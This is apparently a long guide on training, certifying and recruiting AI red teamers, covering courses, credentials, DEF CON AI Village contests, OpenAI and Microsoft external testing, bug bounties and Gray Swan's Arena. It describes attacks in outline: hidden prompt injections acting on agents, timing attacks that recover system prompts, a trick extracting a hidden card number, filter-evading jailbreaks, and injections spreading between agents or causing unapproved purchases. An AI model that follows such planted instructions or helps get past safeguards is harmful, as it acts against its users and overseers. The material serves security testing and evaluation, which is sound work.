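Penetration testers and machine learning engineers need different training to become AI red teamers. Most courses on attacking AI suit penetration testers better. SANS Institute expects students in *SEC536*, its three-day course on penetration testing AI systems, to know web interfaces and application security, and treats a machine learning background as helpful but optional. OffSec, which also sells security training and exams, asks for "solid cybersecurity fundamentals" and only basic familiarity with AI. An engineer who has never tested a website should learn to do that before taking one of these courses.

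### A sequence for each starting point

The proposed sequence below is based on the two candidates' gaps and the main syllabuses. Each stage ends with a task that a colleague can watch the trainee do.

| Stage | Penetration tester | Machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing basics | Trains a small spam filter, builds a chatbot that looks up documents, and shows where each piece of text enters the prompt | Intercepts a chatbot's request to a database, changes the account number, and explains which check is missing |
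| 2. Missing method | Runs one attack 200 times and reports the success rate with a margin of error | Writes a one-page threat model, agrees a scope and stays inside it |
| 3. Applications and agents | Hides an instruction in a document, gets an agent to act on it, and measures how often that works | Does the same, then finds the most valuable thing the agent's permissions can reach |
| 4. The model itself, if the employer trains one | Recovers a planted record from a model's training data | Teaches this stage |
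| 5. Supervised test | Tests a real system beside an experienced colleague, writes the report and retests the fix | The same |

Penetration testers are most likely to skip the second stage. If one of three refund conversations ends in a false promise, the true rate could be from about 6% to 79%. The engineer's count of 23 false promises in 200 conversations narrows that range to between 8% and 17%, which is precise enough to tell whether a fix has made much difference.

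SANS advises penetration testers to take two general hacking courses before SEC536 and an advanced one after it, which is a useful guide for the machine learning engineer too. SANS sells all four courses. A working tester has probably already covered the material in the first two, but the engineer hasn't. The bank's existing penetration testers could teach much of it at no extra cost.

SEC536 fits the third stage. In its 15 labs, students plant false material in the documents a chatbot consults, and attack agents and the servers that connect them to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. One lab covers timing attacks, which can recover a system prompt piece by piece from small differences in response time. In another, an attacker gets text into a chatbot's answer that runs as code in a user's browser. This is an old web flaw that attackers can now exploit through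 a chatbot, and someone trained only in machine learning would probably miss it.

The AI Red Teamer path, which the training company Hack The Box (2025) launched with Google, goes further into the first and fourth stages. Its first two modules teach machine learning theory and have students build models that detect spam and malware. They take up 49 of the syllabus's 230 sections, and a machine learning engineer can skip them. Three modules on evasion take up another 63 sections, while the one on prompt injection has 12. That balance suits someone who will attack fraud detectors or image classifiers, but the evasion modules, about a quarter of the path, would be of little use to a bank that rents a chatbot.

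### The main credentials in late 2026

The names of the credentials are easy to confuse. The Offensive AI Analyst exam from GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, covers using AI to attack other things, with deepfakes, phishing emails and malware. The certification for attacking AI systems is the AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), which GIAC currently sells only to people who also buy an affiliated course. GIAC promised four AI certifications by the end of 2026 and named four courses they would match, none of them SEC536.

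Hack The Box introduced its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) credential in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). OffSec's *AI-300* course leads to the OSAI+ certificate. CompTIA (2025) designed SecAI+ to cover securing AI, using AI for security work, and governing AI. ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, offers Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM). *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists 22 tasks, most of them managerial.

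The SecAI+ price in the table comes from ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*, and the AAISM fees, time limit and entry requirement come from Trainocate's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. Both companies sell training. The other details come from the issuers, including the COAE price, which is from Hack The Box's *Pricing changes on HTB Academy*.

| Credential | Syllabus | Exam | Price | Prerequisites | Date |
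|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) | Prompt injection, document stores, agents, MCP servers, alignment faults | Includes practical tasks in a lab | Sold only with a course for now | SEC536 expects web security knowledge | General sale 9 February 2027 |
| GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) | Using AI for phishing, deepfakes, malware and finding flaws | 56 questions, multiple choice and practical, 2 hours | $999 | None listed | Current pass mark from January 2026 |
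| GIAC AI Platform Security (GAIPS) | Securing generative AI applications and development pipelines | Includes practical tasks in a lab | $999 | None listed | General sale 28 July 2026 |
| GIAC AI Security Automation Engineer (GASAE) | Automating attack simulations and incident response with AI | 82 questions, 3 hours | $999 | None listed | Current pass mark from April 2026 |
| Hack The Box COAE | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, language models, AI applications, defence | 7-day practical assessment with a report | $550 a year, with the course | Designed to follow the 12-module path | 2 April 2026 |
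| OffSec OSAI+ | Language models, groups of agents, document retrieval, AI infrastructure | 24-hour practical attack with documented findings | From $1,749, with the course | Security fundamentals and basic AI knowledge advised | 31 March 2026 |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | AI concepts, securing AI, using AI in security, governance | Up to 60 questions, multiple choice and practical, 60 minutes | $359 | 3–4 years in IT and 2 in security advised | 17 February 2026 |
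| ISACA AAISM | Governance (31%), risk (31%), technologies and controls (38%) | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2.5 hours | $459 for members, $599 for others | CISM or CISSP, two general security certificates | August 2025 |

The exam fee is often the smaller part of the cost. OffSec estimates that AI-300 takes 50 to 100 hours of study. For someone earning $190,000 a year, that is about $5,400 to $10,800 of working time, several times the price of the course. GAIPT is hard to compare with the others without a quote for SEC536, because the $999 GIAC charges for each of its other AI exams doesn't include a course.

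### What the exams can test

A certificate in red teaming should require a working attack and a report that someone else could use. Hack The Box's COAE meets this standard, and *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* lists a "commercial-grade technical report" as a condition of passing. OffSec's candidates break into a simulated company and document what they find while an OffSec employee supervises. Practical DevSecOps offers a cheaper exam, at $1,099, which gives candidates six hours for five practical challenges and another 24 hours to write the report.

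GAIPT's practical tasks are a good sign, but its seven published objectives mostly require candidates to "understand" attacks or "be familiar with" them, and none mentions writing a report. An employer that trains someone through SEC536 should have them write one separately.

Time per question is a quick way to judge the other exams. SecAI+ candidates have about a minute and AAISM candidates have 100 seconds, which is too little time to find and measure a fault that shows up in one conversation in ten. Even the GOAA exam allows only about two minutes per question, though GIAC lets candidates bring notes and includes some practical tasks.

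The shorter exams can still be useful, but they are unsuitable for choosing a red teamer. AAISM could suit the person who keeps the bank's AI inventory. CompTIA itself advises against presenting SecAI+ as a standalone qualification for an AI security job, and recommends it to people who already have security experience.

### How credentials age

Both exams and certificates can go out of date. CompTIA expects to retire the current SecAI+ exam about three years after launch, which would be early 2029. According to Coursera, GIAC certificates last four years, and holders can renew with 36 credits of continuing education instead of a new exam. OffSec awards two certificates for the same exam. OSAI never expires, but OSAI+ expires after three years unless the holder completes further education. Someone who lists OSAI on a CV in 2032 may therefore have been tested on 2026 systems.

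Courses can change much faster than exams. In May 2026, a SANS Institute course syllabus included attacking MCP servers with tricks such as giving a malicious tool a name similar to a trusted tool's. By late November, SANS had rewritten the syllabus, and its summary of agent attacks featured planted plans and poisoned tool descriptions instead. The revision is encouraging, but students who took the course in spring missed some of the new material.

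Some course material will stay useful longer than the rest. The SEC536 syllabus names ten jailbreak techniques, but model developers can train against a particular jailbreak as soon as it becomes popular. Checking who may read which account, or working out how many attempts a measurement needs, will be much the same in five years. A buyer should ask when the issuer last changed the exam itself and which models run in its labs, and should prefer a syllabus that would still be worth learning if every named jailbreak stopped working.

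### Whether employers ask for them

Employers who name certificates in red-team postings still tend to name older, general ones. In its *AI Security Engineer* posting, now closed, the AI security company Lakera preferred certificates such as OSCP, OffSec's penetration testing qualification. In a security posting on the job site Hiring Our Heroes, Microsoft asks for OSCP or similar and at least a year's experience with language models or machine learning. Another posting on the same site, apparently also from Microsoft, lists penetration testing certificates but doesn't require prior knowledge of generative AI. OpenAI's Red Team Specialist posting names no certificate. Gray Swan, which tests models for frontier laboratories, asks for a portfolio in its *Red Team Engineer* posting and tells applicants, "We care more about what you can do than your credentials."

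Five postings are too few to generalise from, and most of the new certificates are less than a year old, so employers may not have caught up yet. Larger counts in neighbouring fields suggest that employers can take a while to adopt new certificates. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) found that most certificates in security job adverts were generic ones useful for several roles. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) counted 16 mentions of a certificate in AI governance in US privacy job postings, compared with 373 for the leading privacy certificate.

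Defence work may be an exception. GIAC says it designed its AI certificates to support 8140, the Defense Department's system for matching qualifications to job roles. Before paying for a certificate, an applicant should check that the department has approved it for the role.

There seems to be no published evidence that certified AI red teamers find more faults, or earn more, than uncertified ones with similar experience. Tech Jack Solutions, a careers site, acknowledges that no salary data exist for AAISM holders, then suggests they can expect to earn at least as much as people with CISM. But AAISM holders must already have CISM or CISSP, so high pay among them wouldn't show that AAISM had raised it. Research on teaching is also limited. Kakkad and colleagues built two hacking challenges that demonstrate a poisoning attack and asked students about them, but they based their recommendations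 on the students' responses rather than on later performance at work.

An employer can collect better evidence cheaply. The bank could have its trainee test a flawed chatbot before the course and another, with different flaws, a month after it. The same graders could mark both tests without knowing which came first. One trainee's scores won't prove much, but a trainee who still misses an open balance lookup needs more practice, even with a certificate.

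### Learning without paying for a certificate

Most of the sequence costs little or nothing. PortSwigger, the maker of Burp Suite, runs a free online academy where a machine learning engineer can practise on deliberately insecure websites, including some with language models attached. In Lakera's free game Gandalf, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, with more defences at each level. The game is a good way for either trainee to spend the first hour, but it doesn't cover permissions or reports.

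Microsoft's AI Red Team teaches a paid course at the Black Hat conference that uses real vulnerabilities from Microsoft products, according to Black Hat (2025). The company has also published a set of its training exercises, the AI Red Teaming Playground Labs, which anyone can run, although learners may have to pay for access to a model. NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute has a self-paced course, Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning, that is closer to the fourth stage. Not all of the institute's courses are free, so this one may have a fee. ORISE's *SANS Institute* page links to free guidelines on securing AI, which are more useful for recommending fixes than for learning attacks.

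People who want structure but not an exam can choose Hack The Box's $30 monthly plan, which includes the same module tiers as the $550 annual plan. Finishing the path in four months would cost $120.

A self-taught applicant with no certificate needs a portfolio. Two or three full reports are better than a page of screenshots. Each report should meet the standard of the bank's hiring test and state who gave permission for the testing and what happened after the fix. Bug bounty reports are the most persuasive because the system's owner has confirmed the fault, but the owner's rules may limit what a researcher can publish. A beginner can write the first report on a chatbot they built and broke themselves, provided they say so. The penetration tester should include a finding with a measured success rate, and the machine learning engineer should include a fault in the software around a model that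 itself worked correctly.

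## Using hacker communities and conferences to learn and recruit

Hacker conferences can help beginners with two or three reports in a portfolio get the criticism they need from experienced people, and can help employers see applicants work before interviewing any. Conferences also spread new techniques, and because the field has few agreed standards, their contest judges help decide what counts as a good finding.

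AI Village, a volunteer group, runs talks, demonstrations and contests at DEF CON in Las Vegas every August. It has announced three public red-teaming exercises since 2023, and its organisers have become some of the harshest critics of AI red teaming.

### The 2023 contest

The idea for the contest came from a demonstration at DEF CON in 2022, where Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, set up image generators and let visitors try to break them. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes one visitor who typed "good nurses" and accidentally got pictures unsuitable for work. Cattell thought a contest could bring security people into the field, since few of them knew any machine learning. The organisers cancelled it in January 2023 because no AI company would commit while people online were already getting ChatGPT to produce embarrassing output. A trial with 30 college students that March,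 and then support from the White House, brought the companies back.

Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire. Participants didn't know whose model they were attacking. Sessions lasted 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop, and participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting the model to do sums wrongly, invent a law or reveal a hidden credit card number. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one student got the card number by telling the model that his name was the credit card number on file and then asking what his name was.

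Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. A rehearsal at Howard University had shown that one person could sort the submissions but shouldn't give the final grades alone. Cattell couldn't grade several of them because he lacked the cultural background.

*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides, reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42% of submissions, although the slides give 45.39%, and about 15% of conversations. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users would encounter these faults, because participants were trying to cause them and submitted only what they thought had worked.

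Bad arithmetic was the easiest fault to produce, and graders accepted 76% of those submissions, according to ITPro Today. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints part of the organisers' later analysis, which found that the most successful attacks looked much like ordinary prompting. Participants asked for a story or a role-play, or confidently stated something false until the model agreed. The analysis suggests that innocent users may do the same by accident when they mention their own opinions, which is probably the contest's most useful finding.

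Readers can't use the results to rank the eight developers, because the published conversations don't name the model, and some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra filters. Participants also favored the tasks they found more fun, holding 2,350 conversations about the credit card and only 191 about whether a model gives inconsistent answers because it is overcautious about minority groups.

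CSET objected that the 2023 contest covered only prompting, and hoped a future one would let hackers use their strongest skills. AI Village's own *Generative Red Team 3* is harsher, saying the contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or show how to improve the models. The contest worked much better as an introduction to the subject, partly because SeedAI, a non-profit co-organiser, flew in 220 students from 18 states.

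### Paying for evidence in 2024

The next exercise tested a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo, along with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a model card, a document stating what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. Participants had to show where OLMo fell short of the card. A panel drawn mainly from the institute and its safety partner acted as the company receiving the reports.

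*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the panel's side. In two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports. The panel asked whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. AI Village's *Rubric* compares this assessment to a crude version of CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

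Most reports failed the first check, usually because they gave a single example of a known kind of fault instead of evidence that the fault was systematic. After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 award for a single good prompt, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

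One security engineer was frustrated when the panel wouldn't accept his one-off jailbreaks as enough evidence. The $50 awards helped, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying for them. After several talks with the judges, he learned to show that a whole class of prompts got past the filter. He left with $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* reports that the top earner, probably the same person, had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

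Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the model card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it invented, and the panel changed the card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the model still behaves the same way and someone asking a chatbot about a lease is unlikely to have read its model card.

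The feedback was the best part of the event for learners. Farley, a participant, asked the judges what a model card was and whether he needed statistics. He then added nine examples and an error rate to a report and resubmitted it. Another participant, whose account is on AI Village's site, misunderstood what qualified and focused on finding a universal jailbreak. The organisers had given little guidance in advance, and McGregor and colleagues recommend publishing examples of successful reports.

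The event also exposed a mistake by the organisers. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, so jailbreaks worked more often than the panel expected. Some reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models more than how either model behaved.

The payout was small, at $7,400 according to McGregor and colleagues, or $7,850 shared among 48 people according to DEF CON Franklin. About one participant in ten earned anything, so money is a poor reason to go to such an event. Gray Swan's online contests pay better and are closer to freelance work. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the exercise "less flashy and more procedural" than its predecessor and considered it a step forward. CSET wasn't quite neutral, since its *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* is by the winner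 of the prize for best single submission.

### DEF CON in 2025 and 2026

The organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, but the 2024 reports showed that some weren't. An evaluation is a set of inputs with code that checks the model's outputs. For example, if a bank's evaluation contains fraud requests only in English, a model could pass it and still help a fraudster who writes in Polish.

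AI Village therefore planned a third exercise for 2025, in which participants would earn bounties for showing that evaluations were wrong or incomplete. The plan was sensible, but AI Village's overview of the programme gives no outcome and still repeats the announcement's line that the exercise would run online "in about a month".

The 2025 conference did have useful talks, several of which Bozdemir summarises in *DEF CON 33* for HackerOne, a company that sells AI red teaming. Speakers from CSET listed the choices that make two red teams reach different results, such as who the testers are, how long they have and which safeguards are switched on. Google's red team distinguished between adversarial testing, adversarial simulation and tests of what a model can do. Google also ran a contest with Airbus that year. Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity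 at DEF CON 33*, describe it as practice in using AI for security work, so a good result is weak evidence of skill at attacking AI.

By August 2026, AI Village had shifted its focus almost entirely to agents. In its main contest, HalCTF, participants built agents to attack the targets instead of attacking them directly. Every agent accessed its model through the same central service, so nobody could win by buying more computing power. The programme also listed 34 research posters, a format new to the village, with their authors there to answer questions.

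AI Village's *Poster Archive* shows how much the standard of evidence has risen since the credit card trick. Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin tested whether a malicious instruction could spread from one agent to another through a shared channel such as Slack. They counted a success only when the second agent took an action it shouldn't have, not when it merely read the instruction. The attack spread in 21 of 26 tests. Another team put text into one product description and got shopping agents to buy things users had never approved. Both teams specified what the attacker controlled and what went wrong.

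### The organisers' case against AI red teaming

In February 2025, DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the conference and the University of Chicago, published its almanack with a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In it, Cattell argues that nobody can properly red-team a model in public until its developer says what the model is supposed to do, and most model cards don't include this. He thinks companies usually use "red teaming" to mean running evaluations for known problems and reporting the scores. A red team should look for unknown problems, and no company can afford to test every possible input.

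He wants AI developers to handle security flaws as software companies do, with a standing programme through which outsiders can report them. Faulty evaluations would count as flaws too. For software, a public catalogue called CVE has numbered known vulnerabilities since 1999. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) quotes him as saying the aim would be to make any break "expensive and short lived".

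His point about documentation is convincing, and the legal advice case supports it. A tester at the bank would have the same trouble if nobody had written down whether the chatbot may discuss mortgages.

His faith in crowds is less convincing. AI Village claimed in its 2025 announcement that a large, creative crowd can find problems better than a few experts. But by the village's own account, more than 2,000 people found no unknown flaws in 2023, while fewer than 500 found some in 2024 with a better task. Judging the reports also takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues write that each of the 200 reports needed a small peer review, and a popular chatbot would attract far more reports. The comparison with CVE is also imperfect, because flaws in models are usually harder to patch than software bugs.

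Nobody seems to have answered Cattell point by point, but others draw milder conclusions from the same problems. The experts at CSET's workshop agreed that the field had no best practices, and CSET considered some ambiguity natural in a practice that is still developing. NIST calls red-teaming competitions "a valuable tool". In one competition, it found a pattern that a company testing only its own model couldn't have found. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

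The most practical reply came from the village's 2026 poster session. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report should contain the threat model, the details of the method, the harms the testers produced and information that helps someone fix them. Any team could adopt that list immediately. DEF CON Franklin is still critical, and its next almanack calls global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative", according to University of Chicago Harris (2026), which wants independent bodies to set them.

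### Choosing a venue

| Venue | Who attends | What counts as a contribution | Who should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, including AI Village | Hackers of all levels, students, company testers | A working demonstration, poster or contest entry | Newcomers, and recruiters who understand the work |
| BSides Las Vegas | The local and wider security community | A talk, often about work in progress | Newcomers with little money |
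| Black Hat | Security managers, senior testers, vendors | A polished talk with consequences for companies | Recruiters and buyers |
| CAMLIS | People who apply machine learning to security | A paper or talk, usually with data | Recruiters looking for both backgrounds |
| IEEE SaTML and the AISec workshop | Academics, doctoral students, laboratory researchers | A peer-reviewed paper with a new result | Researchers |
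| Offensive AI Con and [un]prompted | Practitioners who already attack or defend AI | A technique or tool that works on real systems | Experienced testers |

Black Hat, BSides Las Vegas and DEF CON all took place in August 2026. Beginners can start cheaply by watching live streams from home, as Whittaker did in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (2026). Black Hat alone reported more than 23,000 attendees, according to S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026). A pass to its main talks costs about 30 times as much as a BSides pass, according to *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) by Semgrep, a security vendor that sponsored AI Village. Beginners usually learn more by doing than by listening, and DEF CON's 2026 programme included a hands-on AI workshop for novices, which the training firm Arcanum advertised in its newsletter.

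CAMLIS is less well known but suits this occupation well because it accepts criticism of the field as well as new attacks. Majumdar and colleagues argued in its 2025 proceedings that AI red teaming had lost its original purpose. SaTML and AISec are better for researchers who need academic peer review, though the review can take months and the model may have changed by then. The smaller meetings can change cities or skip a year, so it is worth checking the organiser's page before submitting work or booking a flight.

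Vulnerability researchers can also enter Pwn2Own, whose Berlin contest on 14–16 May 2026 included AI products among its targets. Trend Micro (2026), the organiser, keeps bug details private until the disclosure period ends, so winners may have to wait before showing employers the work behind their result.

A newcomer should publish a write-up of one flaw, as thorough as a portfolio report, and name the developer's claim that the flaw contradicts. A researcher should also publish the code and data so that others can try the attack on newer models. Both should check the system owner's disclosure rules before publishing.

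### Reading a contest result

Recruiters like leaderboards because they seem to have ranked the candidates already. The 2023 leader had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which took skill, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of those faults mattered or how often they would recur. With less than an hour at a laptop, it makes sense for a player to pick an easy challenge, find something that works and move on. On the job, a tester who finds something that works still has to repeat the attempt 200 times and argue about how severe the fault is, which is the slow part.

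Solving a contest's early tasks is also very weak evidence of skill. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that in a contest with more than 200 players, about 98% of active players completed the introductory task but only 34% completed the final one. A recruiter should ask which tasks a candidate solved and ignore the total.

A player may also have had a lot of help from an AI model or teammates. Bozdemir reports a 2025 talk by an Anthropic researcher who had entered Claude in seven hacking contests. Claude finished in the top 3% of one for beginners, and models have improved enormously since. HalCTF openly has agents do the attacking, but it allows teams of up to five, so it is useful to ask entrants which part of the agent they built and what it did when an attack failed.

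Judging by first attempts would have been a mistake in 2024 too. The security engineer had many reports rejected on the first morning, but he finished with the best body of work at the event because he changed his method when the judges explained what was wrong. Recruiters can look for the same ability to learn from feedback by asking candidates for a rejected report and the next version.

An employer with a few weeks to prepare could run its own small contest using AI Village's open-source tools. The village's experience suggests limiting the number of messages on easy challenges, so that players try different ideas instead of persisting until the model complies. The software should record every prompt, because McGregor and colleagues found reports whose arguments didn't match the data. At least two people should grade the entries, and most of the prize money should go to players who can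 show how often a fault occurs. The winners would still need to take the bank's paid test, but the employer would have a much better idea of whom to invite.

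## Contracting domain experts and freelance testers

Many organisations need an attacker for only a few weeks a year, or a toxicologist for three days. Instead of hiring permanently, they can invite individual experts, hire a specialist testing firm, pay for workers by the hour through a data-work vendor, offer a bug bounty, or run a prize contest. Data-work vendors supply people who write, label and judge material for AI developers. The table gives typical terms, though contracts vary a lot.

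| Way of buying | Access | Confidentiality | Pay | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | Often an unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards | Usually a nondisclosure agreement | A fee or grant agreed beforehand | Whether the system is dangerous or wrong in a field its staff don't know |
| Specialist firm | A test copy, documents, sometimes source code | A contract with the firm | A fixed fee or day rate | How far an attacker could get and what to fix |
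| Data-work vendor | A web page for talking to the model | An agreement with each worker, who may not know the client's name | By the hour or task | How the model handles a great variety of requests |
| Bug bounty | The released product | Secrecy until the owner fixes the fault | A reward for each valid report | Faults that its own tests missed |
| Prize contest | An isolated copy, often with the model's name hidden | Secrecy until some time after the contest | Prizes, mostly for the best performers | How models or defences compare under many attackers |

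The bank already plans to use a testing firm, which can agree to report before the launch date, whereas nobody knows when a bounty will produce its first useful report. Inviting experts is worth the effort when only a specialist could recognize a wrong answer. A vendor can supply hundreds of people, which helps if the bank wants to test the chatbot on thousands of differently worded complaints.

A bounty works best on a released product whose owner has already fixed the easy faults. Otherwise the owner pays outsiders for faults a junior tester would find in an afternoon. Contests mostly suit developers that want to compare several models or test a new defence.

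### Experts by invitation

OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign, which is a test of one model or one area of risk. Staff usually choose the initial subjects, because they have seen the early results and know where the model has probably improved. Ideally they turn each subject into questions ("risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"), then look for people who can answer them.

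OpenAI wanted experts in natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, along with people who could judge whether a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading and biased images. Age, gender, location and language can also matter when choosing testers. Some testers work as individuals, and OpenAI keeps a pool of them called the Red Teaming Network. Others belong to academic groups or testing firms.

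What the experts can find depends on which version of the model they get. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four:

| Version | Useful for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Learning what the model could do at its worst | Hard to use, and later training may make the results obsolete |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Testing trained refusals | Differs from what users will get |
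| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Testing filters too | May lack the monitoring and account bans of the real product |
| After release | Testing exactly what users get | Users already have it |

The version of a model that an expert needs depends on what they are testing. A chemist checking whether a model has enough chemical knowledge to help a poisoner needs the version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide the answer. The released product is the right version for a fraud specialist testing whether a criminal could get help from it now.

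OpenAI tells testers what the model can do, which safeguards it has and which risks matter most, though it keeps the instructions open-ended when it is looking for new kinds of risk. Testers report each finding in a standard format, usually with the conversation, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI standardizes the reports because it wants to reuse the findings as automated tests.

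DALL-E 3 is the clearest example. Expert testers found gaps in its defences against misinformation, sexual images and pictures of self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A language model passed users' requests to DALL-E 3, so OpenAI used a classifier built on GPT-4 to check whether that model refused each bad request or rewrote it enough to be acceptable. OpenAI could then repeat the test on later versions with little extra work.

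Testers sometimes find behaviour that doesn't break any rule. Those testing GPT-4o noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, which is unsettling and could help with fraud. OpenAI built safeguards and a test that detects departures from the preset voice. In other cases staff have to decide whether to write a new rule or leave the behaviour alone, and the experts may disagree with their decision.

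Ahmad and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that outside experts make the company's risk assessments more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. This is only partly true, because OpenAI picks the experts, sets their access and chooses what to publish. They are more open about the drawbacks. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford such campaigns, and early access can give a tester's own research or business an unfair lead. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge their answers. Before starting, an expert should settle whether they may publish and use what they learn in their own work.

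### Microsoft's alliance and OpenAI's security partner

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced on 27 July 2026, has two parts, one of which pays for testing. In the other, Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Siva Kumar says the gifts are unrestricted because Microsoft doesn't want to steer the research towards its products or set deliverables.

NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports the same sum for a lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 gifts were that size, Microsoft spent $450,000, less than OpenAI's top advertised salary for one offensive security engineer. A lab can't hire anyone for long with $25,000. Microsoft gets goodwill and contacts in places where it has few testers, but it has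 no claim on any particular result, so these gifts are a poor model for a company with a product to test.

The second part is closer to a contract. Microsoft is building a network of specialists to join its red team's tests when its staff don't know the language, technical field or region involved. Siva Kumar calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases but gives no rates or terms, so anyone Microsoft approaches has reason to ask about pay, secrecy and credit first.

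A security firm can also work inside the client's own team. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from the firm Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Embedded testers can test a fix the same day, but they may pick up the engineers' assumptions about where the faults are, as the Chinese testers in Ren and colleagues' study did. The announcement includes praise for OpenAI from Cathedral's chief executive, so it is partly an advertisement for both companies, and it includes no results yet.

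### What the large bounties pay

OpenAI raised its security bounties in the same month, to a maximum of $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026), a German article that relies on the news site The Decoder, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for report quality, loyalty and temporary campaigns make up the rest of the $172,000.

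OpenAI's five-level loyalty bonus encourages freelancers to keep coming back, and its campaigns pay extra for attacks on new features, where faults are most likely. OpenAI also topped up rewards for reports from the previous 30 days, so nobody lost money by reporting early. Testers can't count on the $172,000 when planning a year's income, because it requires an extraordinary flaw and every bonus at once.

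Microsoft's Zero Day Quest combines a bounty with a contest. From 4 August to 4 October 2025, researchers could report flaws in products such as the Azure cloud service and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the best could win an invitation to a live hacking event at its headquarters in spring 2026. Microsoft offered 50% extra for critical flaws and arranged training from its AI Red Team (Microsoft, 2025). It advertised a total of up to $5 million, but the previous edition paid $1.6 million, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities*. Both figures cover ordinary cloud flaws as well as AI, so they can't be used to estimate what AI red teamers earn.

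Running a bounty also takes staff time for reports that earn no reward, because someone has to read each one and try to reproduce it. OpenAI can spread that work over two programmes and a permanent staff. The bank has one AI security engineer, and a hundred badly written reports could take up a month of the engineer's time. It should first open a bounty to a few invited researchers, with written permission and clear limits, and widen it only when the engineer can keep up.

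### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan's Arena, a website that opened in September 2024, is probably the closest thing AI red teaming has to a public freelance market. People compete there for prizes by attacking AI models, and the best can go on to paid work. Gray Swan sells testing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also sponsor its contests, and publishes safety scores for their models. It therefore benefits when attacks on agents seem alarming and skilled attackers seem scarce.

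By December 2026 Gray Swan had run 19 challenges with 147 models and paid over $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Participants had held 8.5 million conversations, so the prizes come to about 12 cents per conversation.

The best-documented contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule for the attacker to break. In one, the attacker has to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it has information that its user is 14. In another, the attacker tries to make a medical assistant reveal a different patient's records.

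New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves. Participants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which, partly so that they wouldn't favour or avoid a company. Automated systems judged each attempt instantly, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and got a model to break a rule more than 62,000 times.

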